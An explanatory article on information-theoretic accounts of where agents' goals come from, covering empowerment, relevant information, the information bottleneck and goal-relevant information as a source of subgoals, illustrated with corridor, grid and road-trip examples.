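# Information-theoretic accounts of where an agent's goals come from

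## The question and the concepts it needs

Information-theoretic accounts of goals are attempts to derive what an agent pursues or prefers from how it senses and acts on its environment. They measure this two-way connection in bits, using the theory of communication that Claude Shannon published in 1948. The agent can be a bacterium, a person, a robot or a dot in a simulated maze. Most of the work comes from robotics and artificial life, a field that studies the principles of living things by building simple models of them.

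Standard theories of choice don't explain where an agent's goals come from. Decision theory starts from a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome, and works out which choice has the highest expected utility. Reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error, starts from a reward, a number the agent receives after each action, and looks for the behaviour that collects the most reward. Sometimes a person supplies the goal, as when a designer programs a machine or a trainer rewards a dog with treats. The question is what could supply it when nobody designs, trains or commands the agent.

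Natural selection is surely part of the explanation for animals' goals. An animal that burns itself pulls away because it feels pain, not because it has worked out how the burn will affect its chances of leaving offspring. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, describe pain as an evolved stand-in for survival. But Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, point out that populations are small relative to the number of possible behaviours, that an individual can try only a few behaviours in its life, and that one wrong action may kill it. It is hard to see how selection could have fitted a separate drive to every situation. They propose that where no specific drive exists yet, organisms might fall back on a general-purpose utility that depends only on their own sensing and acting. A drive of this kind, which does not depend on a reward supplied for a task,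 is an intrinsic motivation. Salge and colleagues concede that the case for such hypotheses in biology is not conclusive.

A related debate, over Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis", concerns what a reward can express rather than where an agent's goals come from. The hypothesis holds that every goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues set out to specify which requirements a goal must meet for this to be true. In *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, Skalse and Abate argue that some kinds of task, such as risk-averse ones, cannot be captured by any such signal if it may depend only on the current step. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists the hypothesis among the assumptions that the field should relax. Even if the hypothesis held for every goal, something would still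 have to determine which reward the agent gets.

### What there is to derive

The word "goal" has several meanings, and an account that explains where goals come from in one sense may not explain it in the others. Rolf and Asada (2014) observe in *Where do goals come from?* that designers have to handcraft the goals of robots. They define a goal as a set of world states that an agent desires to bring about by its own action. The states in the set may differ in ways that are irrelevant to the goal, such as room temperature when a robot is reaching for an object. A wish for a sunny day doesn't meet the definition because the agent can't bring one about. "Get more reward" doesn't meet it either, because the agent never reaches a state where it has been achieved.

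An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and a subgoal as a step towards something else. Reaching the door, for example, is a subgoal for someone whose final goal is in the next room. An agent can have either kind of goal without representing it explicitly, as long as its behaviour is directed towards it.

A preference is weaker than a goal. Salge and colleagues ask whether it is better to own a corkscrew or not, and expect most people to prefer owning one even when there is no wine bottle to open. This preference ranks two states of the world without making either one a goal. Deriving a goal from a ranking requires a further rule, such as "go to the highest-ranked reachable state", and even that rule does not pick out a single state when several tie for the top.

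These differences matter when judging what a theory has achieved. In *What do You Want to do Today?*, van Dijk, Polani and Nehaniv (2010) derive subgoals but take the final goal as given. They leave open where it comes from, writing that it may be a master's command to a dog or a hungry predator's choice of prey.

### The perception-action loop

Tishby and Polani's *Information Theory of Decisions and Actions* opens with a common definition, from the neuroscientist Joaquín Fuster, of the perception-action cycle as a circular flow of information between an organism and its environment during a sequence of actions "towards a goal". Because this definition already includes a goal, anyone who wants to explain where goals come from has to describe the cycle without one.

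The usual description of an agent and its world is a causal network, a diagram in which each arrow stands for a direct influence. At each time step, the agent's sensor reading depends on the state of the world, though the reading may be incomplete or noisy. The reading and the agent's memory determine the probability of each action. The action and the current state of the world then produce the next state. In the simplest version, the agent has no memory, so the probability of each action depends only on the sensor reading.

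The arrows in the network do not distinguish the agent from its surroundings. Daniel Polani, a computer scientist at the University of Hertfordshire and co-author of much of this literature, acknowledged in a 2016 interview for the Convergent Science Network podcast that memory and world occupy symmetrical places in the network. He speculated that physics largely constrains the world's arrows, while evolution or learning can rewire memory almost freely. The interviewer also asked whether the diagram lacked an internal drive, such as a need for energy. Polani replied that the memory variable could include one. However, the network does not require a drive, so the loop by itself contains no goal.

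A corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right, can illustrate the remaining terms. An agent occupies one cell at a time and has three actions: left, right and stay. Moves always succeed, except that "left" in cell 1 and "right" in cell 5 run into a wall and leave the agent where it was. Unless stated otherwise, the agent can see which cell it is in, so the world state and the sensor reading are the same, and "state" refers to both.

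A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, written π(a|s). "Always go right" is a policy, and so is picking among the three actions at random. A reward function attaches a number to each step. Suppose the agent receives 1 when it arrives in cell 5, where the task ends, and 0 otherwise. The expected utility of an action under a policy is the reward it brings at once plus the reward the agent can expect afterwards, usually with a discount for delay:

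U(s,a) = Σ P(s′|s,a) · [R(s,a,s′) + γ · (expected utility from s′ onwards)]

Here P(s′|s,a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, R is the reward for that step, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9 and a policy of always going right, the step right is worth 1 in cell 4, 0.9 in cell 3, 0.81 in cell 2 and 0.729 in cell 1. An optimal policy maximizes expected utility.

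If the reward moves to cell 1, the best policy reverses, although the cells, walls and moves stay the same. Because the corridor is symmetrical, the agent's only reason to favour one end is the reward.

### Measuring the loop in bits

Entropy is the measure of uncertainty about a variable before anyone observes it:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, because its result is easier to predict. Entropy is zero when the outcome is certain and highest when all outcomes are equally likely.

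Conditional entropy, H(X|Y), is the uncertainty about X that remains on average once one knows Y. Mutual information is the difference that knowing Y makes:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Suppose it rains on half of all days, and a forecast is right 90% of the time, whether it predicts rain or dry weather. The forecast reduces uncertainty about the weather from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, so the mutual information between them is 0.53 bits. Mutual information is symmetrical, so knowing the weather reduces uncertainty about the forecast by the same amount. It is zero when the two variables are independent.

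Often a third variable has to be held fixed. Conditional mutual information, I(X;Y|Z) = H(X|Z) − H(X|Y,Z), is how much learning Y reduces uncertainty about X for someone who already knows Z. For example, suppose a lamp has two switches, each set by a fair coin flip, and is on when they are in different positions. The mutual information between the first switch and the lamp is 0 bits, because the first switch's position alone doesn't help predict whether the lamp is on. The conditional mutual information given the second switch is 1 bit, because the two positions together determine whether the lamp is on. Similarly, a traveller's destination may not help predict whether she will turn left or right until one also knows where she is, which is why van Dijk and colleagues measure the information between goal and action given the state.

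Channel capacity is the largest mutual information that any choice of input probabilities can achieve:

C = max I(X;Y), taken over all p(x)

Suppose a telegraph has two symbols and delivers the wrong one a tenth of the time. An operator who always sends the same symbol transmits 0 bits per symbol. One who sends the first symbol nine times in ten transmits 0.21 bits per symbol, and one who uses both equally often transmits 0.53. No other mixture does better, so the channel's capacity is 0.53 bits per symbol. The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm is a standard iterative procedure for finding the capacity of larger channels. Mutual information is a concave function of the input probabilities, as Tishby and Polani point out, so there are no lower local maxima where the algorithm could get stuck.

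In the perception-action loop, the mutual information between states and actions depends on the policy the agent follows, whereas the capacity of the channel from actions to later sensor readings depends on what the agent could do, regardless of what it does. To call this influence, one must also know what happens when someone sets the action deliberately. Salge and colleagues explain that observation alone is not enough, because a common cause of the action and the reading could make it look as if one affected the other.

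In the corridor example, suppose the agent is equally likely to be in any of the five cells. The entropy of its position is then log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. Suppose also that instead of seeing, it can only feel whether there is a wall on its left, a wall on its right, or no wall. In cells 1 and 5, this reading identifies its position. In the other three cells, it feels no wall and could be in any of the three, so its remaining uncertainty is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. This happens with probability 3/5, so the average remaining uncertainty is 0.95 bits, and the mutual information between position and touch is 2.32 − 0.95 = 1.37 bits.

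### Why the attempt is surprising

If food is in cell 5 and a trap is in cell 1, swapping them changes none of the numbers in the last paragraph. Shannon's theory ignores such differences by design. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon (1948) took the fundamental problem to be reproducing at one point a message selected at another, and what the message is about makes no difference to an engineer with that problem. In *Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver's Introduction*, Weaver warned readers not to confuse information with meaning, because a message full of meaning and one that is pure nonsense can be equal in information.

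An information measure that doesn't distinguish food from a trap seems a poor source of goals. Rolf and Asada reject a closely related idea, that goals can be found in the statistics of an agent's input. They argue that these statistics cannot reveal a desire or a value, so they build goals from rewards, which already express one. They show that any reward function can be recast as a goal together with a way for the agent to detect the effects of its own actions. This result is useful, but it leaves open where the reward comes from. Weaver considered meaning irrelevant to the engineering of communication, but added that the engineering could still bear on meaning.

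### Football robots and two strategies

Tishby and Polani describe recent work on the perception-action cycle as a revival of the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby's 1956 attempt to treat control as a matter of information. Polani told the Convergent Science Network that he came to the idea by asking how a species discovers that a sensory channel carries something relevant to its survival, given that evolution can search only close to where it already is. He needed a way to separate relevant information from the rest, and found one in a 1999 article on the "information bottleneck" method. The work that followed is in the style of artificial life research, and van Dijk and colleagues cite that field's motto, "life as it could be", in defence of their minimal models.

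Another starting point was robot football. Polani recalled that his group wanted to model agents that would go to the ball and kick it without being told to, and so without an external reward function. A robot beside a ball can change more of what it will later see than a robot alone in an empty part of the pitch. Once the group had the perception-action loop, they could state this idea precisely as empowerment, the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to its later sensor readings. The name comes from the social sciences, where it refers to disenfranchised people who realise that they can change their situation and can also perceive the change. Polani gave this account about a decade after the first papers on empowerment appeared in 2005, but it fits what others report. *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (2025), a paper on how children and adults learn about causes,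 traces empowerment to evolutionary computation and an attempt to specify how intelligence might emerge in very simple organisms. *Information Driven Self-Organization of Complex Robotic Behaviors* counts empowerment among the efforts to find general mechanisms that give robots more autonomy.

Two strategies have come out of this history. One takes a goal as given and penalises the agent's use of information. Optimal policies are ordinarily calculated without regard to how much processing they require, and Tishby and Polani object that simple organisms cannot sustain that much. Limiting an agent's processing gives its behaviour a structure that the goal alone does not determine. The basic quantity is relevant information, the least information about the state that the agent needs to achieve a given level of utility.

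The other strategy assumes no goal and ranks states by an informational quantity. Empowerment is the best-known example. Klyubin and colleagues claim that, for a given loop and environment, empowerment "systematically induces natural preferred states". Polani put it more boldly in the interview, saying "You give it a dynamics, and it gives you goals", then adding "more or less". He regarded the two strategies as orthogonal, since empowerment as defined does not account for the resources that processing uses. He said some work had combined them, but he had no general statement about how an agent should balance the two.

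## How much information a given goal needs, and what comes with it

An agent that already has a goal must still find out enough about its surroundings to reach it, and some goals demand more than others. Measuring the demand means separating information that bears on the goal from information that doesn't. The information bottleneck, the 1999 method of Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek, makes such a separation possible by bringing in another variable. Let X be a full set of weather readings and Y whether it will rain tomorrow. The method looks for a summary T of the readings that is as short as possible and still predicts the rain well. In the form that van Dijk (2013), in *Informational Constraints and Organisation of Behaviour*, gives it, the task is to minimise

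I(X;T) − β · I(T;Y)

over all ways of summarising X. I(X;T) is how much of the readings the summary retains, I(T;Y) is how much it reveals about the rain, and β fixes how much a bit of prediction counts against a bit retained. A reading with no bearing on rain adds to I(X;T) and nothing to I(T;Y), so the best summary drops it.

### From prediction to action

In *Relevant Information in Optimized Persistence vs. Progeny Strategies* (2006), Polani, Nehaniv and colleagues used the agent's own actions as Y, so that the choice of Y would not depend on an outside observer. They cite the biologist Jakob von Uexküll, who regarded stimuli as triggers for particular behaviours. On this view, a fact about the world is relevant to an animal only if it can guide what the animal does. The information an agent uses is then I(S;A), the mutual information between state and action. It is zero if the agent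 chooses actions with the same probabilities in every state, and it equals the entropy of the state if the agent takes a different action in each one.

Relevant information is the smallest I(S;A) among the policies that reach a given level of utility. Salge's *Information-Theoretic Models of Social Interaction* illustrates it with small payoff tables. If four equally likely states each have a different best action, an optimal agent needs 2 bits. It needs none if one action is best in every state, or if the payoff depends on the state but not on the action. In the latter case, learning the state would tell the agent what payoff to expect but wouldn't help the agent increase it.

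An older measure from decision analysis, the "value of information", is the utility an agent gains by knowing something, so it has the same units as the utility. Relevant information is measured in bits, which makes tasks with unrelated payoffs comparable.

A definition from 2001 had considered only strictly optimal actions and gave all the optimal actions in a state equal probability. Polani and colleagues found two faults in it. Take two equally likely states, one in which only action 1 is optimal and one in which actions 1 and 2 are equally good. An agent that tosses a coin whenever both are good uses 0.31 bits to tell the states apart, although it could always take action 1, earn just as much and use none. The other fault appears in a quiz show with 100,000 behind one door and 99,999 behind the other. Finding the better door takes 1 bit, exactly as if the other door hid nothing, but hardly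 anyone would call that bit relevant. Both faults disappear if one looks instead for the policy that minimises

I(S;A) − β · E[U(S,A)]

where E[U(S,A)] is the expected utility averaged over states and actions. The trade-off parameter β is an exchange rate between utility and bits. When it is very high, the agent gives up no utility, and saves information only by choosing among equally good actions. When it is low, a gain of 1 in 100,000 isn't worth a bit.

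### Calculating the cheapest policy

With fixed utilities, this is almost exactly a problem that Shannon had already posed, known as rate-distortion: how few bits must a channel carry if the errors at the far end are to stay below a given level? Here the policy is the channel and lost utility is the error. A version of the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm solves it by repeating two calculations:

π(a|s) = p(a) · exp[β · U(s,a)] / Z(s)

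p(a) = Σ p(s) · π(a|s)

Z(s) makes the probabilities in each state add up to 1, and p(a) is how often the agent takes action a across all states. So p(a) is the agent's habit, and the agent departs from it in each state only as far as the utility there justifies.

One of Salge's tables shows how much information this can save. Each of four states has one action with a reward of 2, one with a reward of 1 and two with no reward. Always choosing the best action takes 2 bits. Salge notes that an agent can average 1.5 with 1 bit, by finding out only which pair of states it is in. The formula gives a strategy that reaches the same average with only 0.57 bits, because it allows occasional bad choices that would take more information to rule out. The agent picks the best action 9 times in 14, the next best 3 times in 14 and each unrewarded action once in 14.

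Most tasks take several steps, and the value of a step depends on what the agent does afterwards. Polani and colleagues therefore alternate between two stages. Starting from any policy, they compute the expected utility of each action under that policy by value iteration, which means applying the recursive formula for utility repeatedly until the values stop changing. They then use those utilities to compute a new policy, and repeat both stages with it.

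Suppose the goal is in cell 3 of the corridor, each step has a utility of −1, and the agent is equally likely to start in any of the other four cells. We can leave out "stay", which never helps. If the agent begins by tossing a coin between left and right, it takes 4 steps on average to reach the goal from cell 2 and 6 from cell 1. Stepping right from cell 2 reaches the goal in 1 step, whereas stepping left leads to an expected total of 7. From cell 1, the expected totals are 5 for right and 7 for left. With β = 1, the new policy therefore goes right with probability 0.998 in cell 2 and 0.88 in cell 1. Under this better policy, a wrong step takes fewer steps to correct, so the utilities differ less and the next round lowers the probabilities to 0.89 and 0.76. They settle at 0.92 and 0.78, and cells 4 and 5 mirror cells 2 and 1. The agent now uses 0.42 bits and takes 1.83 steps on average.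 As β rises, the agent comes closer to always stepping towards the goal, which takes 1.5 steps and 1 bit. As β falls towards zero, it comes closer to tossing the coin every time, which takes 5 steps and is the best an agent can do without looking.

Convergence is guaranteed only when the utilities are fixed. Polani and colleagues had no proof that the alternating procedure converges, though it settled on a single solution in all their examples. Van Dijk still had no proof in 2013.

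Their own test was a simulated colony of cells that can reproduce once it reaches a critical size. At each step the colony stakes some of its cells on growth. The staked cells double in number with a probability below one half and otherwise die, while a fixed fraction of the remaining cells die. The state is the colony's current size, and utility is the probability of reaching the critical size. When half of the unstaked cells die at each step, the optimal policy needs 4.84 bits and succeeds about 28% of the time, averaged over starting sizes. A policy calculated with β = 100 needs only 1.73 bits, nearly two thirds less, and still succeeds about 27% of the time.

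### What sets the price

If the goal is in cell 5 of the corridor, "always go right" is optimal and uses 0 bits. If it is in cell 3, an optimal agent must go right in cells 1 and 2 and left in cells 4 and 5, which takes 1 bit. A goal in cell 2 or 4 needs 0.81 bits, because the agent must go one way from three of the other cells and the opposite way from the fourth. The centre is the nearest goal on average, at 1.5 steps against 2.5 for either end, but it needs the most information. Van Dijk found the same pattern in a walled grid, where an optimal policy needed 0.35 bits for a goal in the corner and 1.19 bits for a goal in the middle. An agent using practically no information still achieved an expected utility of 0.67 with the corner goal, out of a possible reward of 1, compared with 0.13 with the middle goal. It did better with the corner goal because it could drift towards the corner and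 let the walls stop it.

How much information a goal needs also depends on the agent's body. Polani (2011), in *An Informational Perspective on How the Embodiment Can Relieve Cognitive Burden*, assumes that the agent has the same set of actions wherever it is, since an embodied agent "takes its actions with it". In ordinary decision theory this assumption hardly matters, because renaming the actions in every cell would leave the shortest paths and their utilities unchanged. But the names matter a great deal when the information the agent needs is also taken into account.

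In a twisted world, the action labels are scrambled from place to place, so the command that moves the agent right in one cell may move it left in the next. Swapping "left" and "right" in cells 2 and 4 of the corridor leaves cell 5 as close as before, but the agent now has to issue "right" in cells 1 and 3 and "left" in cells 2 and 4, so a goal that needed 0 bits needs 1. If all three commands are shuffled at random in each cell, reaching cell 5 optimally takes 1.13 bits on average, and only one shuffle in 27 keeps it at 0. A twist can also reduce the information a goal needs. If the labels are swapped in cells 4 and 5 only, the command "right" leads to cell 3 from everywhere, so the centre needs 0 bits, while the right-hand end needs 0.81. Polani argues that what matters is how the environment relates to the particular task and to the way the agent is linked into its world, so no arrangement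 of labels is simple or complicated in itself. He connects this with "morphological computation", the idea in robotics that a suitable body does some of the work a controller would otherwise have to do.

Salge proves that, for any level of performance an agent can still reach with an incomplete sensor, it needs at least as much information as it would with a perfect one, and sometimes more. This is because every policy possible with an incomplete sensor is also possible with a perfect one, but the incomplete sensor may rule out the policy that needs the least information.

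When the goal is in cell 3, the agent that can only feel whether there is a wall beside it knows which way to go in cells 1 and 5. Cells 2 and 4 feel the same, so the best it can do there is pick left or right with equal probability. It takes 3.5 steps on average and uses 0.5 bits. An agent that can see its position could match that average by going the right way 61% of the time in every cell, which takes less than 0.04 bits. The agent with the poor sensor needs more information because it has to make full use of its readings at the walls to make up for not being able to tell cells 2 and 4 apart.

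### Whether organisms economise

The information parsimony hypothesis holds that organisms process no more information than their behaviour requires, because processing uses resources. If they used information freely, we could learn little about living things from any of the above. Salge distinguishes parsimony from a limit on capacity. An organism with limited capacity might use all the information it could get, whereas a parsimonious one would use less whenever less was enough. He treats the hypothesis as a working assumption and doesn't try to prove it.

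Van Dijk answers two objections. The first is that a closely related hypothesis has already failed. In the 1950s Fred Attneave and Horace Barlow predicted that the brain would remove redundancy from sensory messages, but Barlow later concluded that redundancy probably increases at higher levels, where there are many more neurons. Van Dijk replies that parsimony concerns discarding unimportant information, which matters even more if the brain represents the important information many times over. The second objection is that some senses don't seem economical at all. Rods in a toad's retina respond to a single photon, and a viper's heat sensor can detect differences of 0.003 degrees. Van Dijk responds with the examples of cavefish that have lost their sight and moths that have lost their hearing. In his view, selection for performance favors sharper senses, selection for economy favors the opposite,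 and a species ends up where the two balance.

That is reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis hard to test, because sharp senses count as evidence that performance mattered and lost senses count as evidence that economy mattered. A test would have to measure how well an animal performs a task and how much information it uses, then compare that amount with the calculated minimum for that level of performance.

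If organisms do economise on information, they will have preferences beyond those their goals dictate. Van Dijk and Polani (2011), in *Look-Ahead Relevant Information*, observe that the standard calculation treats the probability of each state as fixed, although an agent's policy affects which states it reaches. They assign to each state the information the agent needs there plus all it can expect to need from then on, just as utility adds up future rewards. A traveller might then prefer a longer, well-trodden path to a short cut through dense forest, because the path demands less attention. In his later experiments, van Dijk found that such agents avoided states with unpredictable outcomes and acted to make their world simpler. Economising creates these preferences between states only for an agent that already has a goal.

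### Surplus information and new goals

Parsimony seems to make it difficult for a species to acquire new goals. If its senses provide only the information its present behaviour requires, a new behaviour would lack the information it needs, and a sharper sense would use resources without any benefit until a behaviour arose to exploit it. The senses and the behaviour would have to change at the same time. Van Dijk proposes a solution based on what he calls concomitant information, which is useless for the present goal but which an agent cannot avoid taking in along with the useful information.

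A sensor that is minimal for one goal can provide enough information to pursue others. In a square room of four cells with the goal in the north-east corner, the agent must go east from the north-west cell and north from the south-east cell, but can do either from the south-west cell. Under the optimal policy that needs the least information, it tosses a coin in the south-west cell. If the agent is equally likely to be in any of these three cells, its actions provide 0.67 bits of information about where it is. But to know when to toss the coin, it needs a sensor that tells all three cells apart, which takes 1.58 bits. If it can also tell when it has reached the goal, it has all the information it needs to head for any cell in the room.

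Van Dijk tested the idea in a simulated grid of seven by seven cells whose opposite edges are joined. The agent is penalised 1 for every step and 5 for entering any of three dangerous cells. The other 46 cells are the possible goals. For a given starting goal, he calculated the optimal policy that used the least information, then used the information bottleneck to find the smallest sensor that could support it. Next he measured how well an agent with this fixed sensor could do if it learned to pursue each of the other goals. It came close to its original performance on a group of them. As a control, he replaced the sensor reading with the action the agent would have taken for its original goal, which left only the information relevant to that goal. Performance was significantly worse for many goals, which suggests that the sensor's surplus information had helped the agent pursue them.

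A lineage could therefore drift from goal to goal. It takes up a goal that its existing sensor happens to serve, the sensor adapts to that goal, and the new sensor provides different surplus information, which makes further goals achievable. Sensor and behaviour never have to change together. In a variant of the simulation, the agent kept its old goals and extended its sensor whenever it added a new one. After it had adapted to 7 of the 46 goals, the sensor allowed nearly optimal performance on all of them, and after 7 more it was fully optimal. Van Dijk suggests this is why evolution might favour ever sharper senses even though each improvement requires resources.

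Van Dijk's biological example is a parasitic fly, *Therobia leonidei*. Related flies have a balloon-like organ that detects movements of the head. In *Therobia* this organ has become an ear, which the fly uses to find its bush-cricket hosts. If the original organ also picked up some sound, the fly's ancestors could have begun to use that sound before the organ changed. This fits the hypothesis, but van Dijk gives no measurements of what the ancestral organ detected.

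The simulation has no genes, mutations or competing animals either. A rule switches the agent to whichever remaining goal its sensor serves best, and van Dijk leaves open what would make a real species switch, though he mentions competition and evolutionary drift as possibilities. He also claims that the surplus follows from a general law, the data processing inequality, which says that a sensor must supply at least as much information about the world as the actions based on it reveal. In his simulations it supplied two to three times as much, but the inequality also allows the two amounts to be equal. For example, when the goal is in the centre of the corridor, a sensor that reports only which side of the goal the agent is on supplies 1 bit, and the agent uses all of it. The size of the surplus depends on the task, and nobody has shown that natural tasks usually leave enough to make new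 goals possible.

### Parsimony without a goal

In van Dijk's simulation, each of the 46 goals comes with a reward for reaching it. Surplus information affects which goals an agent could pursue successfully, and the reward function makes one of them worth pursuing. Relevant information also depends on a reward, since calculating it requires a utility U(s,a). For their colony, Polani and colleagues borrow a utility from evolutionary biology, where some researchers describe life as an "existential game" in which winnings are useful only for keeping the player in the game. This utility is plausible for a colony of cells, but it is not derived from information theory.

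Van Dijk and Polani note that minimising the information an agent takes in will not generally make it successful. Every policy that ignores the state brings I(S;A) to its minimum of zero. Van Dijk points out that β must therefore approach zero without reaching it. Any positive β, however small, still lets utility select the best of the policies that use no information. At zero, utility no longer counts, so in the corridor "always left", "always right", a random choice and "always stay" all score the same. If moving carries any penalty, the best policy is to stay still.

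## How subgoals arise from limits on goal-relevant information

Van Dijk gives the example of someone who walks into a kitchen and may want to make either tea or a sandwich. The kitchen doesn't determine which, so an agent with several possible goals must use information about its current goal as well as its surroundings. If processing information takes resources, the agent should economise on both kinds. In 2010, van Dijk and colleagues worked out how such an agent would behave and found that using less goal information breaks a long task into stages.

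They add a variable G to the perception-action loop, which stands for the agent's current goal. The goal comes from a fixed set and stays the same until the agent reaches it or gives it up. Each goal has its own reward function, so the utility of an action now depends on the goal as well as the state, and so does the policy, π(a|s,g). The agent looks for the policy that minimises

I(G;A|S) − β · E[U(S,G,A)]

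Here I(G;A|S) is how much knowing the goal reduces uncertainty about the action once the state is known. Goal-relevant information is the smallest I(G;A|S) possible at a given level of utility. It is the counterpart of relevant information, which concerns the state instead of the goal.

Suppose the goal in the corridor is equally likely to be any of the four cells the agent isn't in. Naming the goal would take 2 bits, but the agent always needs less than that to choose its next step. In cell 1 it goes right whatever the goal, so it needs 0 bits. In cell 2 the goal lies to the right three times in four, so it needs 0.81 bits. In cell 3 the goal is equally likely to be on either side, so it needs 1 bit. Cells 4 and 5 mirror cells 2 and 1, and the average over the five cells is 0.52 bits.

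The iterative method for relevant information also works here, with one change to the formula for the policy:

π(a|s,g) = p(a|s) · exp[β · U(s,g,a)] / Z(s,g)

The agent now has a separate habit p(a|s) for each state s, which is its behavior there averaged over all its goals. Suppose three quarters of the agent's goals lie to the right of a fork and the rest to the left, and a correct turn is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. Turning correctly every time takes 0.81 bits of information about the goal. With β = 2, the agent turns correctly 88% of the time and uses only 0.28 bits. With β = 1, it turns right regardless of its goal and is correct 75% of the time.

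### When an agent needs new information

The amount of goal information an agent needs in a place doesn't reveal whether it has needed the same information before. Van Dijk and colleagues compare the agent with a bee, which at first has to consider only which patch of flowers it is flying to, and has to consider the individual flowers once it gets there. To detect such changes, they calculate how much of the goal information used at a given step the agent had not already used in its earlier actions:

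I(G; A_t | A_0, …, A_{t−1}, s_t)

Polani gave a simple example in his interview with the Convergent Science Network. A driver in Barcelona who has to choose between Lisbon and Granada can take the road to Madrid and decide there. Adding Marseille, which lies in the opposite direction, as a third and equally likely destination makes it possible to count the bits. Two of the three destinations require the road to Madrid, so choosing the road out of Barcelona takes 0.918 bits of goal information. In Madrid, the driver has to choose between Lisbon and Granada, which takes 1 bit. The driver gets to Madrid on two trips out of three, so the average for the whole journey is

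0.918 + 2/3 · 1 = 1.585 = log₂ 3

This is exactly the information needed to identify one of three equally likely destinations. The driver uses all of it, in two stages.

According to van Dijk and colleagues, an agent achieves a subgoal when new information about its goal begins to guide its actions. For example, Madrid is a subgoal for a driver heading to Lisbon or Granada, because the route from there depends on the destination. Zaragoza, which the driver passes on the way to Madrid, is not a subgoal, because every driver in this example who reaches it continues to Madrid.

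The formula takes earlier actions into account, so it counts only new information. A driver who started in Madrid and could be bound for any of the three cities would need 1.585 bits there. One who has come from Barcelona has already ruled out Marseille, so only 1 bit is new. The difference is larger in the corridor. Choosing an action in cell 3 takes the most goal information of any cell, but an agent that arrives there from cell 2 and hasn't reached its goal must keep going right, so none of that information is new. If the task ends when the agent reaches its goal, the corridor contains no subgoals in this sense, because the agent makes one decision at the start and then carries it out.

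### The six rooms

Van Dijk and colleagues tested the method in a simulated grid of six rooms connected by doorways. Each free cell was equally likely to be the goal. The agent could move north, east, south or west, and a move into a wall had no effect. It received a reward of 1 on reaching the goal, with a discount factor of 0.9.

An agent with half the goal information that the optimal policy uses could still achieve close to 90% of the maximum utility. In an interview, Polani suggested when an agent might accept this trade-off. Someone running to catch a train heads for the middle of the doorway and doesn't mind brushing the frame. If running through doors to catch trains were an Olympic event, he said, athletes would train for years to do it perfectly and wouldn't care how much information it required. They would have a very high β in the formula.

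As in the corridor, an agent following the optimal policy needed more goal information in the middle of the grid than near its edges. It needed less next to a wall because fewer moves were useful there, and it often needed less in a doorway than in the neighbouring cells because only two moves were useful. The amount of goal information needed peaked in front of doorways, sometimes several cells away, and most clearly at crossing points, where the lines leading to different doorways meet.

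New goal information had a different pattern, with the largest transitions at doorways and corners. Van Dijk and colleagues averaged it over sequences of up to five steps and compared pairs of cells where the agent needed almost the same total goal information. In one pair, the agent needed much more new information in the cell in front of a doorway than in the other cell, where it had already been using most of the information it needed. Before a doorway, the agent has to know whether its goal is in the next room. After entering, it no longer needs that information and has to know where in the room the goal is.

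These results match what most people would consider the stages of a walk through a building, although the program had no definition of a doorway. But the layout is an easy test, since other methods also pick out doorways, some by counting how often an agent visits a state and others by analysing the map of possible moves for bottlenecks. Van Dijk and colleagues object that each of these methods builds in a designer's view of a good subgoal. They also note that hardly anyone had compared how well the methods perform, and they did not do so themselves.

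*Grounding subgoals in information transitions* (2011) describes a way to turn the transition states automatically into a hierarchical policy, using the options model, a standard scheme in reinforcement learning. An option is a whole course of action, such as "go to the doorway", that an agent can select in a single decision.

### Preferred routes and two kinds of subgoal

In his later thesis, van Dijk repeated the analysis in a larger grid of rooms, where each step carried a penalty of 1 until the agent reached its goal. Identifying the goal took 9.4 bits. The optimal policy that used the least goal information needed only 1.06 bits at a time, and no policy could use more than 2 bits because there were only four possible actions. Van Dijk concluded that an agent could keep its full goal in a persistent store and load a small part of it into working memory when it has to act.

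Limiting goal information also changed the agent's routes. An open room usually has many equally short paths to a doorway. An agent that chose among them at random spread out over the floor, whereas the agent with limited goal information kept to a lattice of lines that ran straight towards the doorways. Van Dijk calls this ritualised behaviour. It follows from the formula, because the agent uses less goal information when it takes the same action in a given place for as many goals as possible. The agent therefore prefers some routes over others that are equally good for reaching its goal. The routes for many different goals also converge on the same few cells, which makes it more reasonable to call the transition states subgoals.

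Van Dijk then measured how much old goal information the agent could discard in each cell and how much new information it had to load. Both amounts were high around doorways. Once through a doorway, the agent no longer needs to know which one to take. At crossing points the agent had to load a lot of new information, but the amount it could discard did not peak, because its new choice only added detail to what it already knew about where it was going. He treats doorways and crossing points as distinct types of subgoal. Methods that look for bottlenecks in the map would find the doorways but not necessarily the crossing points, which may lie in the middle of an open floor.

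He also suggests that the discarding at doorways might be related to experiments in which people forgot things after walking through a door, but he doesn't compare his model with their data. The simulated agent also has no working memory. Its policy depends on the current cell and the full goal, and it could consult both afresh at every step. The figures for loading and discarding describe what a memory would have to do if it kept everything that earlier decisions had used.

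### Late decisions and hidden goals

Van Dijk and colleagues interpret the economical agent's behaviour in two ways. One is least commitment, a term from automated planning for leaving a choice open until it has to be made. If going north suits every goal and going east suits only some of them, the agent goes north. If its goal later changes, the steps it has already taken are more likely to suit the new goal too. Planning programs usually have this property because their designers built it in, whereas here it follows from the limit on goal-relevant information. Van Dijk and colleagues relate least commitment to empowerment, which leads an agent to keep its options open even when it has no task.

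Polani sees further advantages for organisms. A driver who always goes to Madrid first can learn the main roads and ignore the side roads to Granada and Lisbon until they matter. Conflicting goals also don't have to cause problems as long as the same road leads to all of them.

Suppose that a coast road from Barcelona to Granada is just as short as the road through Madrid. A driver who takes it on every trip to Granada must use all 1.585 bits in Barcelona, because each of the three destinations now has its own road. Going through Madrid reduces this to 0.918 bits and leaves the rest for later. The total is 1.585 bits on average either way, because reaching a destination requires enough information to tell it from the others. But the route through Madrid requires less information at any one decision and gives the driver time to change plans.

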